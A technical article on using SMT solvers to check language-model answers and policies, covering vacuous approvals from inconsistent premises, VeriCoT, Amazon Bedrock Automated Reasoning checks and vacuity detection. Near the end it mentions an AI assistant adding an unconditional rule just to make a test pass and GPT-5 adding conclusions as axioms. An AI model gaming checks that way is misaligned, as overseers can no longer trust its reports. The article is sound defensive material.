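A check that ran only the refutation test would approve both the transfer with a genuine approval and the transfer with the faulty entry, and would report the same reason for each. The original example had no rule about permission, so without the faulty entry its verdict is "undetermined".

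The offline test catches rules that contradict each other in every case, such as two different daily limits. It can't replace the tests on each request, because other rules, such as the one about large transfers and the exception for a customer's own accounts, conflict only in certain cases. It does help with diagnosis, because if M passed and a request then produces "unsat" twice, the facts of that request must have contributed to the contradiction.

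A designer can save some queries. If the refutation test returns "sat", the claim doesn't follow, and a check that only has to approve or refuse can stop there. If one case produces many claims, the designer can test M ∧ P once, and after a "sat" answer each claim needs only the refutation test. *Sequent-Prover* defines its verdicts in this order, testing the premises alone before testing the claim. Amazon's commercial checks also report several kinds of finding instead of a plain pass or fail.

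Running both queries improves ordinary verdicts too. In one problem that *Sequent-Prover* describes, the claim is that Tom will rent at the Olive Garden. The deposit there is at least $2,000, and Tom will rent only if it is under $1,500. A small language model added the negated claim, got "sat", and answered "uncertain". It never ran the query with the claim itself, which would have returned "unsat" and shown that the claim was false. After training, the same model ran both queries and got the answer right.

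In another transcript, the inconsistent outcome exposed premises the model had invented. The question was whether an animal called Rockie is a turtle, and the original premises left this open. The trained model got "sat" twice, which was enough to answer "uncertain", but it went on to add its own premises that rabbits, squirrels and turtles are separate kinds of animal. It then got "unsat" twice. It tested the enlarged set of premises alone, found it unsatisfiable, removed its additions and answered "uncertain". This is one hand-picked example, but the procedure is easy to build into a check and doesn't depend on a model learning it.

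### When the solver cannot decide

Each query can also return "unknown" or run out of time, which leaves five more combinations to deal with.

| M ∧ P ∧ ¬C | M ∧ P ∧ C | What the answers establish |
|---|---|---|
| unsat | unknown | Either the claim follows or the premises are inconsistent |
| unknown | sat | The premises are consistent; the claim may or may not follow |
| sat | unknown | The premises are consistent and the claim does not follow |
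| unknown | unsat | Either the premises refute the claim or they are inconsistent |
| unknown | unknown | Nothing |

The safe rule is to approve only if the refutation test returns "unsat" and the consistency test then returns "sat". The dangerous case is "unsat" followed by "unknown", where the refutation test has succeeded but the consistency test is incomplete. A programmer who writes "approve unless the second answer is unsat" will approve this case, although nobody has shown that the premises are consistent.

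A refused request can be retried with a longer time limit or a simpler encoding. Testing M ∧ P without the claim may also help. If the refutation test has returned "unsat", C is true in every situation that satisfies the premises, so any situation the solver finds for M ∧ P completes the proof that C follows. This is logically equivalent to testing M ∧ P ∧ C, but one form may be easier to solve. If that fails as well, the request should go to a person. Slow queries will sometimes make customers wait, but they can't cause a transfer to be approved.

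The check should record cases where the solver reaches no result separately from claims that the premises leave undetermined. *Sequent-Prover* puts solver failures, timeouts and malformed formulas in a separate category, "unresolved". *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) instead labels a query that exceeds 30 seconds "unknown", the same label its benchmark uses for questions the premises leave open. Undetermined claims and timeouts both lead to a refusal, but resolving an undetermined claim requires more facts, while resolving a timeout requires a better encoding.

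### Where a solver can always answer

Whether a solver can settle every query depends on the language of the formulas. In propositional logic, which has only true-or-false symbols and connectives, *n* symbols have 2ⁿ combinations of values, so a program could in principle try them all. Satisfiability is therefore decidable, meaning that some procedure always reaches the correct answer. It is also decidable for linear arithmetic without quantifiers (expressions such as "for every" and "there is"). The transfer example is of this kind, since the QF_LIA in its first line stands for quantifier-free linear integer arithmetic. Satisfiability remains decidable when formulas also contain function symbols with no fixed meaning, but not when they can multiply unknown integers by one another.

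First-order logic lets formulas quantify over any collection of things, and no procedure can decide whether any given first-order formula is satisfiable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved this in 1936. One way to prove it is to write, for any computer program, formulas that describe its starting state and the effect of each step, and a formula stating that the program never halts. These formulas are satisfiable together exactly when the program runs forever. A procedure that decided satisfiability would therefore also decide which programs halt, and Turing proved that no procedure can do that.

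Confirming that first-order premises are consistent is harder than confirming that they are inconsistent. First-order logic is complete, as *Beyond Correctness* notes, so every entailment has a finite proof. If the premises are inconsistent, a systematic search through all proofs will eventually find a contradiction. If they are satisfiable, there may be no finite proof of that for any search to find. In principle, a solver can always reach the "unsat" that a naive check takes as success, but it can't always reach the "sat" that a consistency test requires.

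A staffing policy can make a consistency check run forever. Suppose every approver must have a more senior approver, anyone senior to your senior is also senior to you, and nobody is senior to themselves. No finite staff can satisfy these rules, because somebody would have to be at the top. An infinite staff can, so the rules don't lead to a contradiction. A search for a contradiction will therefore never end, and neither will a search through larger and larger finite staffs for one that satisfies the rules.

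A real bank cannot follow the policy. If the premises list the employees by name and state that there are no others, "every approver" becomes a finite list of conditions, and the solver can return "unsat". Replacing general statements with their instances is called grounding. Salla and colleagues also ground the policy rules in their benchmark over finite domains to keep them decidable. Listing the people and accounts in a case is usually practical, since a request rarely involves many of them.

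### What a satisfying assignment proves

A solver that returns "sat" can normally also supply a satisfying assignment, which is a set of values for the symbols that makes every formula true. One such assignment proves that the formulas are consistent. If the formulas have no quantifiers, anyone can check the assignment by substituting the values and doing the arithmetic, without trusting the solver's search. Logicians call a structure that makes a set of formulas true a model (unrelated to language models), and a finite model has finitely many objects.

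*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), which is about detecting secretly altered compilers, uses finite models to check that the assumptions behind three formal proofs are consistent. A program called mace4 found a model for each proof's assumptions, so none of the proofs rests on contradictory assumptions. The models are trivial (in some, every constant is 0), but a trivial model is enough to show consistency.

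A solver might satisfy a safety policy's rules with an assignment in which the amount is 0 and there are no customers or approvals. This assignment proves that the rules don't contradict each other, but not that they can apply to a normal working day, so the test on each request has to include that request's facts. Reading the assignment is also an easy way to spot a missing rule, because it often contains absurd values such as a negative transfer.

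### Gandolfi's algebraic test

Even a decidable problem can take too long to solve. Gandolfi, whose experiments with GPT-o1 used contradictory assumptions about probabilities, also built a test that decides whether such assumptions are consistent. The test covers statements about the expected values of finitely many random quantities and turns each statement into polynomial equations and inequalities. The assumptions are consistent exactly when some point satisfies all of these equations and inequalities.

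The earlier example with P(A) = 0.7, P(B) = 0.6 and P(A and B) = 0.2 shows the idea. Write *w* for the probability of both events, *x* for A alone, *y* for B alone and *z* for neither. The assumptions become:

```
w + x = 0.7     w + y = 0.6     w = 0.2
w + x + y + z = 1
w, x, y, z ≥ 0
```

The first line gives *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0.4, so *z* would have to be −0.1, which the last line rules out. These conditions are linear. Assuming that A and B are independent would add the quadratic equation *w* = (*w* + *x*)(*w* + *y*), and Gandolfi's test would then need a method that handles polynomials.

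The method is cylindrical decomposition. It divides the space of possible values into finitely many cells, chosen so that no polynomial changes sign inside a cell. Checking one point in each cell then settles whether any point meets all the conditions. Gandolfi ran it in the mathematics program Mathematica on the inconsistent examples:

| Events or variables | Time to detect the inconsistency |
|---|---|
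| 1 | 1.2 milliseconds |
| 2 (four examples) | 0.9 to 2.9 milliseconds |
| 3 | 24.5 milliseconds |
| 4 | 43.6 milliseconds |
| 5 | no answer, apparently after more than a million milliseconds (about 17 minutes) |

The number of cells can grow extremely fast as variables are added, so the jump at five variables is not surprising. When Gandolfi rewrote the same example with a single variable, the test took 1.2 milliseconds. Rewriting may help far more than a longer time limit, but someone has to notice that a simpler form exists. GPT-o1 recognized the five-variable inconsistency when the prompt raised the possibility. Its answer would be a good reason to check the assumptions, but they would not have been proved consistent if it had found nothing wrong.

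### Testing premises together

When a check gathers premises from several places, testing each new premise separately against the existing ones can miss a contradiction between the new premises. Suppose the only existing premise is that the amount is 1,500. One database adds "the customer is verified" and another adds "the customer is not verified". Each addition is consistent with the existing premise, but the two additions contradict each other. In symbols, if S is the set of existing premises, S ∧ a and S ∧ ¬a can both be satisfiable, but S ∧ a ∧ ¬a never is.

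Testing every pair of premises can also miss a contradiction. In the bank's original example, any two of the three premises can be true together, so the solver finds the contradiction only when it receives all three.

The check can fix this by testing all the premises together, which takes a single query. It can also add premises one at a time, testing each against all those already accepted, including the other new ones. The accepted set is then consistent, but it depends on the order in which the premises arrive. If the wrong entry about verification comes first, the check will keep it and discard the correct one.

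### Reasoning chains and the order of tests

Premises accumulate when a check follows a language model's reasoning step by step and uses each accepted step to support later ones. *VeriCoT* describes an algorithm for this. It keeps a store of formulas, here called S, which starts empty and grows to include both premises and accepted steps. For each step of the reasoning, it does the following:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula F. If the translation fails, the algorithm records the step as "untranslatable" and moves on.
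2. If S entails ¬F, the algorithm records a "contradiction" and leaves F out of the store.
3. If S entails F, the step passes and F enters the store.
4. If neither holds, a language model proposes supporting premises from the source text or from common knowledge. Call their conjunction Q. The solver tests whether Q is consistent with S, and another language model can judge whether Q is acceptable.
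5. If S and Q together entail F, the step passes, and Q and F both enter the store. If not, the algorithm records the step as "ungrounded".

A chain counts as valid only if every step passes. The paper's running example concerns Charlie, who was born in 2005. The step "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" doesn't follow from the year of birth alone, so the language model supplies the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The paper also states that the step "Charlie is at most 15" would contradict this premise, but the premise sets only an upper limit of 18, and an age of 14 satisfies both. By the formulas given, that step is undetermined, and the algorithm should record it as ungrounded. Refuting it would require a lower limit on Charlie's age.

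The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because if S becomes inconsistent, it entails both F and ¬F for every later step. All of these steps then fail because the contradiction test comes first, but they would pass if the order were reversed. The algorithm therefore fails safely without testing S by itself, though its error messages will wrongly identify each new step, rather than S, as the source of the fault.

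This protection works only if the solver returns a result. If S is inconsistent but the contradiction test times out, and the program treats the timeout as "no contradiction found", the entailment test might then return "unsat" and the step would pass. An implementation should therefore stop if step 2 times out.

*VeriCoT* also describes step 4 in two different ways. In the overview, Q is tested as a whole against the store. In the detailed text, the language model generates several candidates that are meant not to contradict each other, each candidate is tested separately, and those that pass are joined into Q. If the model proposes both a and ¬a, each can pass its separate test. Q is then inconsistent, so S and Q entail F whatever F is, and the step passes vacuously. The store is now inconsistent as well, so the next step will fail the contradiction test. But if this happens at the last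 step, the whole chain passes. An implementation that follows the overview avoids this, because the solver will find that Q can't be true together with S.

Read literally, the overview has a smaller flaw of the same kind. After recording a step as ungrounded, the procedure it describes still adds F and Q to the store, having checked that each is consistent with S but not that they are consistent with each other. The chain has already failed by then, so nothing is wrongly approved, but every later step may appear as a contradiction in the feedback the language model uses to correct itself.

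### A placeholder that means "false"

*VeriCoT*'s translation stage contains another possible source of inconsistency. When the existing vocabulary has no symbol for something in a sentence, the language model can output this in place of a formula:

```
; charlie age <18 -- UNTRANSLATABLE
(assert false)
```

The program then asks for new declarations and retries up to three times before giving up on the step or discarding the premise. The placeholder `false` is only a signal here, but it is also a legitimate formula that no situation satisfies, so a single copy among the premises would make them inconsistent. A check that tests only entailment would then pass every claim because one sentence had been hard to translate.

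*VeriCoT* has some protection even if `false`, the signal for a failed translation, is treated as an ordinary formula. A candidate premise of `false` fails the consistency test, and a step translated as `false` fails the contradiction test. If `false` got into the store, all later steps would fail. Using `true` instead would be no better, because a premise of `true` silently drops a rule, and a claim of `true` follows from any consistent premises, so even the two-query check would approve it. It is safer to report a failed translation outside the logic, as an error that the program must handle before it calls the solver.

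### How often the chains pass

*VeriCoT* reports results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on three datasets. ProofWriter contains small artificial sets of facts and rules, BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts, and the SARA part of LegalBench tests reasoning about tax law. Precision here is the share of passing chains whose final answer was correct.

| Dataset | Problems | Chains that pass | Precision | Accuracy on all problems |
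|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 400 | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 340 | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| LegalBench-SARA | 367 | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

A pass is informative on ProofWriter, where it raises the chance of a correct answer by 18 points. On BioASQ the gain is under 3 points, or two or three answers among the roughly 86 chains that passed. On the legal dataset it is roughly four answers among about 56 passing chains. On all three datasets, most chains failed, most often because a step was ungrounded. When the model used the feedback to revise its failed chains, pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%. Precision fell by 4 points on ProofWriter and changed by 2 points or less on the others.

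These figures measure whether the final answers were right, and a right answer can come from a bad chain. One of the BioASQ examples shows how a chain can satisfy every consistency test and still go wrong. The question is whether connexin hemichannels, a type of channel in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. The original chain failed because it claimed that these channels admit large therapeutic molecules, while the store limited them to molecules of at most 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) and defined the large ones as heavier. The revised chain passed. Its premises include the following:

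- Any molecule that enters through a connexin hemichannel weighs at most 1,000 daltons.
- Every macromolecule weighs more than 1,000 daltons.
- Every macromolecule can enter through any Cx43 channel.
- Every Cx43 channel is a connexin hemichannel.

The final step adds that a Cx43 channel exists. The solver correctly finds the formulas satisfiable, but they can all be true only if there are no macromolecules, since any macromolecule would have to weigh both more and less than the limit. That situation is biologically unrealistic. If a later question named an actual macromolecule, the store would become inconsistent, just as the bank's rules do when a customer moves a large sum between their own accounts.

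### Testing each step's own support

A check can also avoid a growing store by testing each step against only the statements it cites. Ansari and Liza (2026) did this in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* for P-FOLIO, which adds human-written step-by-step explanations to the FOLIO problems. Each step lists the premises or earlier steps it relies on. OpenAI's o3-mini translated the steps, and Z3 tested whether the cited statements entail each one. Ansari and Liza separately tested whether the cited statements were satisfiable, and didn't count a step as passing if those statements were inconsistent.

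The study's final set had 386 problems, all with satisfiable original premises. Inconsistent support was still one of the reasons for setting steps aside, because a step may cite earlier steps, and a wrong earlier step can contradict the premises. Of the 1,305 steps that reached the entailment test, 1,075 passed and 230 failed. Of the failures, 191 did follow from the problem's full set of premises, so the usual fault was an incomplete citation.

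When the cited support for each step is tested, a contradiction affects only the steps that cite both sides of it. The chain as a whole can still be inconsistent. If one step cites a and another cites ¬a, the support for each is satisfiable and both steps can pass. The full set of premises therefore needs a separate test, which Ansari and Liza also ran.

### Answers that must agree with each other

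A model's answers to two related questions can also each be plausible even though they cannot both be true. Salla and colleagues built a benchmark to measure this, with 390 cases and 2,450 groups of related questions on topics such as scheduling, access rules and diagnosis. Each group averages about five questions, and for each question the model must label a statement as entailed, contradicted or unknown.

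An answer of "entailed" adds the statement as a formula, "contradicted" adds its negation, and "unknown" adds nothing. A solver then tests whether the case's premises and all the formulas from the group's answers are satisfiable together. The main score is the share of groups that pass this test.

| Method (average of five models) | Correct answers | Groups with consistent answers |
|---|---|---|
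| The model alone | 77% | 52% |
| A solver test after each answer | 78% | 84% |
| The test, plus repair guided by the solver | 81% | 91% |

In the repair step, the solver identifies a set of answers that conflict, and the model revises the latest one or withdraws an earlier one. Repair raised the share of consistent groups from 56% to 94% for DeepSeek-R1, the best of the five models. Taking a majority vote over 20 attempts at each question gave that model slightly more correct answers (86%, against 85% with repair), but it left only 63% of the groups consistent and took considerably longer.

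A system that always answered "unknown" would score 100% for consistency, because that answer commits it to nothing. Salla and colleagues report that the proportion of "unknown" answers hardly changed, so more frequent use of that answer doesn't explain the gains. A little caution about the labels is warranted, because the paper describes their checking in two ways. It says in one place that a solver verified all of them, but in another it describes a solver check on 50 cases, which found no errors, and cites agreement between human annotators as the evidence for the rest.

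The solver test in this benchmark checks only compatibility. If the premises leave a statement open, the test accepts a wrong answer of "entailed" and then uses that answer to constrain later ones. A check that approves only claims that follow from the premises avoids this problem. If the premises are satisfiable, some situation makes them and every claim that follows from them true, so all claims approved from the same premises are consistent with each other. In a long conversation the premises change as users add facts, so the check has to test M ∧ P again after every addition. Claims it approved earlier remain consistent with the new premises only if it has kept the old premises or tested those claims again.

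## How Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks treat conflicting rules

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks report inconsistent premises separately from success. They are part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for applications that use language models. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, released them to customers in August 2025 (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* describes the system and has two versions, one by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) and a later one by An, Bayless and colleagues. How well the checks protect against false validity depends on the order in which the service applies its tests and on what the customer's application does with the result.

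### From a policy document to formulas

The Policy Model Creator translates the written policy into SMT-LIB in advance. It splits the document into passages, and a language model writes variables and rules for each one. The program then combines the results, merging variables whose text has a similar meaning and renaming variables that share a name but not a meaning. This should prevent most cases of one concept having two names, although two kinds of bank balance with similar descriptions could presumably still be merged into one variable.

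A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, far too many for anyone to check for conflicts by eye.

The rules contain no quantifiers, but they may multiply unknown numbers together. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that such non-linear arithmetic can lead to a timeout or a "too complex" result.

When a chatbot answers a question, a second component, the Answer Verifier, translates the question and answer into pairs of "premises" and claims. By "premises" Amazon means the facts stated in the conversation, not the rules. Suppose an employee writes "I'm full-time and I've been here for 18 months. Can I take parental leave?" and the chatbot answers yes. The facts are `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and the claim is `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. As before, M stands for the rules, P for the facts and C for the claim.

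### Why the order of the tests matters

The solver compares each claim with the rules and facts, which leads to one of four findings:

| Finding | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | The facts contradict the rules |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | The claim must be false |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | The claim must be true |
| Satisfiable | M ∧ P ⊭ C and M ∧ P ⊭ ¬C | The claim may be true or false |

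Amazon's checks return "Impossible" when M ⊨ ¬P, which is equivalent to M ∧ P being unsatisfiable, so "Impossible" means inconsistent premises. Confusingly, Amazon calls an undetermined claim "Satisfiable".

Bayless and colleagues illustrate a Satisfiable finding with a senior who has $35.40 and wants to visit a park in the low season. A chatbot answers that this is not enough. The normal price is $35.75, which is 60% of $37.50, plus a $10 fee, plus 10% tax. But visitors can buy $15 of credits for $9. Using credits reduces the senior discount to 25%, so the price before tax rises to $38.125. The visitor pays $9 for the credits and $23.125 in cash, which comes to $35.34 with tax. The chatbot's answer is therefore true unless the visitor buys credits. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the answer correct.

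When rules and facts conflict, M ∧ P entails both C and ¬C, so the conditions for Impossible, Invalid and Valid all hold. The service returns exactly one type per finding, so the result depends on which condition it tests first:

| Tested first | Result when rules and facts conflict |
|---|---|
| Valid | The check approves every claim |
| Invalid | The check rejects every claim and blames the claim |
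| Impossible | The check reports the conflict |

Bayless and colleagues list the conditions without specifying an order. An engineer could follow every definition, test for Valid first, and build a check that approves anything when the rules conflict. An and colleagues specify that Impossible comes before Invalid, and Invalid before Valid.

AWS's reference page for programmers, *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding*, removes only half of the overlap. It defines a claim as invalid only if a different claim is consistent with the facts and rules, which cannot happen when the facts and rules conflict. Its definition of a valid claim has no such condition. Adding "and M ∧ P is satisfiable" to both definitions would make the order irrelevant.

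### A passenger denied boarding

Bayless and colleagues found a conflict of this kind in an airline's refund policy. Near the beginning, the policy refuses refunds to passengers who didn't travel although their flight operated. Further on, it lists special circumstances in which such passengers may get a refund after all. The translation turned these passages into two separate rules:

```
; the refusal rule
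(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel))
    (not isRefundEligible))

; the refund rule
(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING)
    isRefundEligible)
```

A passenger writes that the flight operated but that they did not travel because the airline denied them boarding. The chatbot answers that they are eligible for a refund. The verifier translates the exchange correctly:

```
; the facts
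(and didFlightOperate
     (not didPassengerTravel)
     (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING))

; the claim
isRefundEligible
```

The flight operated and the passenger did not travel, so the refusal rule yields "not eligible". The airline denied the passenger boarding, so the refund rule yields "eligible". With M standing for these two rules, the solver's answers are:

| Formulas | Answer | What an entailment test alone would conclude |
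|---|---|---|
| M | sat | – |
| M ∧ P | unsat | – |
| M ∧ P ∧ ¬C | unsat | "Eligible" follows |
| M ∧ P ∧ C | unsat | "Not eligible" follows |

An entailment test alone would confirm both the chatbot's answer and the opposite answer. Amazon's service instead reports Impossible and returns the two conflicting rules as the explanation.

The chatbot's answer was right, but the refusal rule was wrong because it lacked its exceptions. This fault is hard to spot in a check that tests only entailment, because correct answers about denied boarding still pass. A tester would discover it only by trying a wrong answer and seeing that it also passes.

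The Impossible test can also miss a conflict between rules when the passenger leaves out a relevant fact. Suppose the same passenger writes only "I was denied boarding. Am I eligible for a refund?" The rules are consistent with this fact, since the flight might not have operated. The refund rule applies, so "eligible" is Valid. If the passenger instead writes only "My flight operated but I didn't travel", the refusal rule applies, so "not eligible" is Valid. The same person can get opposite answers, each with a correct proof, depending on which facts they mention.

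Writing the exception into the refusal rule fixes this case:

```
(=> (and didFlightOperate
         (not didPassengerTravel)
         (not (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING)))
    (not isRefundEligible))
```

For the full question, "eligible" is now Valid and "not eligible" is Invalid. For the passenger who mentions only that the flight operated and they didn't travel, both answers are Satisfiable, and the application can ask why they didn't travel. The general reason for writing exceptions this way, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices*, is that formal logic has no priorities between rules, so all of them apply at once.

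### Agreement between several translations

These findings are only as good as the translation of the conversation. The service therefore has several language models translate it independently, three by default, and uses a solver to compare the meanings of the results. The confidence in a pair of facts P and claim C is the share of translations that support it. A translation T supports the pair if it meets two conditions:

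```
T ⊨ (P → C)     T entails "if P, then C"
T ⊭ ¬P          T does not rule out P
```

The second condition prevents a vacuous pass. In the parental leave example, suppose two models correctly translate the exchange as "if the employee is full-time and has 18 months' service, they are eligible", while a third wrongly produces only the claim "the employee is not full-time". This claim makes the "if" part of the correct translation false, so it entails the whole "if … then" statement. Without the second condition, the wrong translation would count as support, and the correct translation would score 3 out of 3 instead of 2 out of 3.

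By default, all three translations must support a pair. If they don't, the service returns "TranslationAmbiguous" and does not decide the claim. Customers can lower this threshold to get more definite results, but this increases the risk of wrong translations. In the version by Bayless and colleagues, the algorithm requires the support to be non-vacuous, but the plain-language summary doesn't mention this, so someone who built a check from the summary would leave it out. An and colleagues add the requirement to the summary.

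Taken literally, the algorithm would return TranslationAmbiguous when a user's own statements contradict each other, as in "I'm full-time and also part-time". If P cannot be true, every translation entails ¬P, so none supports the pair and its confidence is zero. The algorithm checks confidence before it tests for Impossible. However, AWS's documentation uses the same sentence as an example of an Impossible finding. Both results prevent approval, but a tester should be prepared for either.

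Comparing translations can't reveal conflicts in the policy, because the comparison doesn't use the rules. Even if three models translated the denied-boarding question identically, the finding would still be Impossible.

### Common causes of Impossible findings

Apart from users who contradict themselves, most documented causes lie in the policy, where a team can look for them before release. Each time the service builds a policy, it produces a quality report that lists rules that may conflict. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives this example:

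```
(=> isFullTime eligibleForLeave)
(=> (<= tenureMonths 6) (not eligibleForLeave))
```

The two rules contradict each other for a full-time employee with three months' service. A full-time employee with two years' service gets a normal result, because only the rule about full-time employees applies. Two descriptions of how conflicting rules behave are therefore too broad for this example. The troubleshooting guide says that conflicting rules produce Impossible for every request that involves them, and AWS's *Use Kiro CLI with an Automated Reasoning policy* says that they do so for all requests.

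AWS suggests merging the two rules into one that makes full-time employees with more than six months' service eligible. This removes the conflict, but it also removes the rule that newer employees are ineligible. The claim that someone with three months' service is eligible would then be Satisfiable instead of Invalid. If the policy is meant to exclude newer employees, the team should keep that exclusion as a separate rule, which would not contradict the merged one.

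AWS describes rules without an "if" as the most common and most damaging mistake. A model might reduce a paragraph about parental leave to the single formula `eligibleForParentalLeave`, which makes everybody eligible. If the facts include "I'm not eligible", the result is then Impossible. By Amazon's definitions, such a rule can also cause wrong approvals. If no other rule contradicts it, the claim "you are eligible" is Valid even for an employee who started yesterday. Rules without an "if" are useful for limits that always hold, such as `(>= accountBalance 0)`, where a negative balance should produce an Impossible finding.

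A badly chosen variable type can have the same effect as a conflicting rule. If `customerType` can be either VETERAN or TEACHER, a customer who is both produces contradictory facts. Two separate true-or-false variables avoid this.

AWS also lists circular dependencies between rules as a cause. In classical logic, a circle leads to a contradiction only if it connects a statement with its own negation in both directions, as in "if approved, then not approved" and "if not approved, then approved". Other circles are consistent. For example, "if approved, then verified" and "if verified, then approved" are both true when a transfer is neither approved nor verified.

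### Testing a policy before release

AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends two kinds of test. In the first, the service generates scenarios that the rules allow, and a person judges whether each one makes sense. In the second, the team writes questions and answers, along with the finding it expects for each, which tests the translation as well as the rules.

Generated scenarios are good at exposing missing rules, such as one that would stop an employee with three months' service from getting leave. They are less suitable for finding conflicts. The airline's original rules allow no situation in which a flight operates and a passenger misses it because the airline denied them boarding. The generator can therefore never produce this case, and a reviewer would have to notice that it is missing. A test written for this case finds the conflict immediately, because it returns Impossible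 where the team expected Valid.

The service also produces a fidelity report, which scores how accurately the rules reflect the source document and links each rule to the sentences it came from. This helps users find rules that the document doesn't support. But the airline's refusal rule is a fair translation of its source sentence, so it could score well and still conflict with the refund rule.

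The console shows conflicting rules as warnings, so the customer has to act on them. A team that releases policies automatically can download the quality report and stop the release if the report lists any conflicts. The team should check the report again whenever it imports another document, because the new rules may conflict with the old ones.

AWS has also automated some policy repairs. In June 2026, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduced a process that works out which changes would make a policy pass the customer's tests. Such changes need careful review. AWS warns in a guide that Kiro CLI, an AI assistant that can edit these policies, may add a rule without an "if" just to make a test pass. The test then passes, but the policy gives everyone the same answer. GPT-5 similarly added conclusions as axioms when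 it couldn't find proofs.

### What people found when they reviewed a policy

Bayless and colleagues found the denied-boarding conflict in a small study of how much human review helps. They compared two versions of the airline's policy, the unedited automatic translation and one that people had revised with the service's tools. They tested both on statements from the policy, questions and answers from a language model, and questions and answers from three people.

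TranslationAmbiguous findings and NoTranslations findings (returned when text doesn't match any variable) usually meant that variables were missing or badly described. Impossible findings consistently revealed subtle conflicts between rules. These conflicts recurred because the translation had failed to connect a rule with its exception in another section of the document.

Some problems needed a decision about what the airline meant. The policy allows refunds for delays of at least five hours, but it doesn't specify whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight. It is also unclear how the policy treats a death on the day of travel rather than before it. A solver can't resolve either question, and a language model could only guess.

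Revising this one policy took several person-hours. Afterwards, the check approved 20 of the 44 correct answers instead of 11, and wrongly approved none instead of two. Only about a third of the tests were new to the people who revised the policy, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller. Several hours is a modest amount of work for a policy that a company will use thousands of times, but a policy with more than a thousand rules would presumably take much longer.

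### What the application must do with the result

The service doesn't block anything. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* explains that it only returns findings, and that the customer's application decides whether to show the answer. A programmer could undo the protection with one line:

```
# Unsafe: also serves "impossible", "tooComplex" and None
if result != "invalid":
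    serve(response)

# Safer: serves only answers that passed
if result == "valid":
    serve(response)
```

The unsafe version treats Impossible as "no violation found", which brings back the original problem. Every answer about a passenger denied boarding would reach the customer, whether it granted or refused a refund.

One response can contain several claims, each with its own finding. AWS recommends acting on the worst finding, ranked from worst to best as TranslationAmbiguous, Impossible, Invalid, Satisfiable and Valid. A response with two Valid findings and one Impossible finding therefore counts as Impossible.

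AWS gives two different recommendations for handling Impossible findings. A flowchart in the integration guide sends them back to the language model, which rewrites the answer, while a table further down recommends asking the user to clarify the question. The evidence favors asking the user. An and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers for up to five rounds, and 83.3% of those that started as Invalid and 68.8% of those that started as Satisfiable became Valid, but none that started as Impossible did. This is expected from the definition, M ⊨ ¬P, which doesn't include the claim, so rewriting the claim can't change the finding unless the new answer also changes the facts.

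Asking the user helps if the user's statements contradict each other, but the passenger who was denied boarding has nothing to clarify. Asking may even hide the fault. If the passenger replies with a shorter question that omits a fact, the conflict disappears, and the check confirms whichever answer the remaining facts support. The application should therefore keep the facts from earlier messages when it retries.

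An Impossible finding can help decide who should deal with it. It can list the contradicting rules, and it can include a warning that the translation contradicts itself even without any rules. If the finding has a warning but lists no rules, the user's statements or their translation are probably at fault, so it makes sense to ask the user a question. If the finding lists rules, the application should withhold the answer and send the case to whoever maintains the policy.

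An application can also fail to notice that a check never ran. Two of the three ways of calling the service require the programmer to mark the text for checking. If they forget, the request succeeds without an error, and the only sign is that the `automatedReasoningPolicyUnits` field is 0. AWS's sample code then returns `None` because there are no findings, and the unsafe version above serves the answer.

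A Valid result may cover only part of an answer. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which could be Valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The service lists such untranslated parts separately and may add a NoTranslations finding. AWS's sample code ranks that finding as less serious than Valid, so an answer with both findings counts as Valid overall. A cautious application should also check the lists of untranslated facts and claims before it serves the answer.

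## Detecting a success that did not depend on the conclusion

Amazon's service finds inconsistent premises by testing the rules and facts. Another approach tests whether a successful check would have passed whatever the claim was. If so, the pass is no evidence for the claim. Engineers who verify computer chips developed this approach in the 1990s. It also catches some vacuous passes that occur when the premises are consistent.

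### A system that never makes a request

In model checking, a program checks every possible behavior of a system, such as a chip design, against a specification written in logic. If some behavior violates the specification, the program returns it as a counterexample. If none does, most model checkers just report success.

A standard example of a specification is "every request is eventually followed by a grant". In temporal logic, which describes how things change over time, it looks like this:

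```
G(req → F grant)
```

G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". A system that never makes a request satisfies this formula, because its "if" part is never true. So if an engineer leaves the request line disconnected by mistake, the system meets the specification even when the circuit that issues grants doesn't work.

Beatty and Bryant described this problem in 1994 as *antecedent failure*, the antecedent being the "if" part. Engineers can guard against it by writing a second specification by hand, for instance that a request can occur. *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, by Armoni, Fix and colleagues, describes this rather unsystematic approach as the usual one in industry at the time.

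In 1997 Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa proposed an automatic test based on a more general definition. A specification passes vacuously if it contains a part that could be replaced by any other formula without making the specification fail. In a system without requests, "grant" is such a part of "every request is eventually followed by a grant", because the specification would pass whatever replaced it. Beer and colleagues reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of the chip's environment. The figure comes from one laboratory's experience, and mistakes are probably most common in first runs.

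### Replacing one part of a specification

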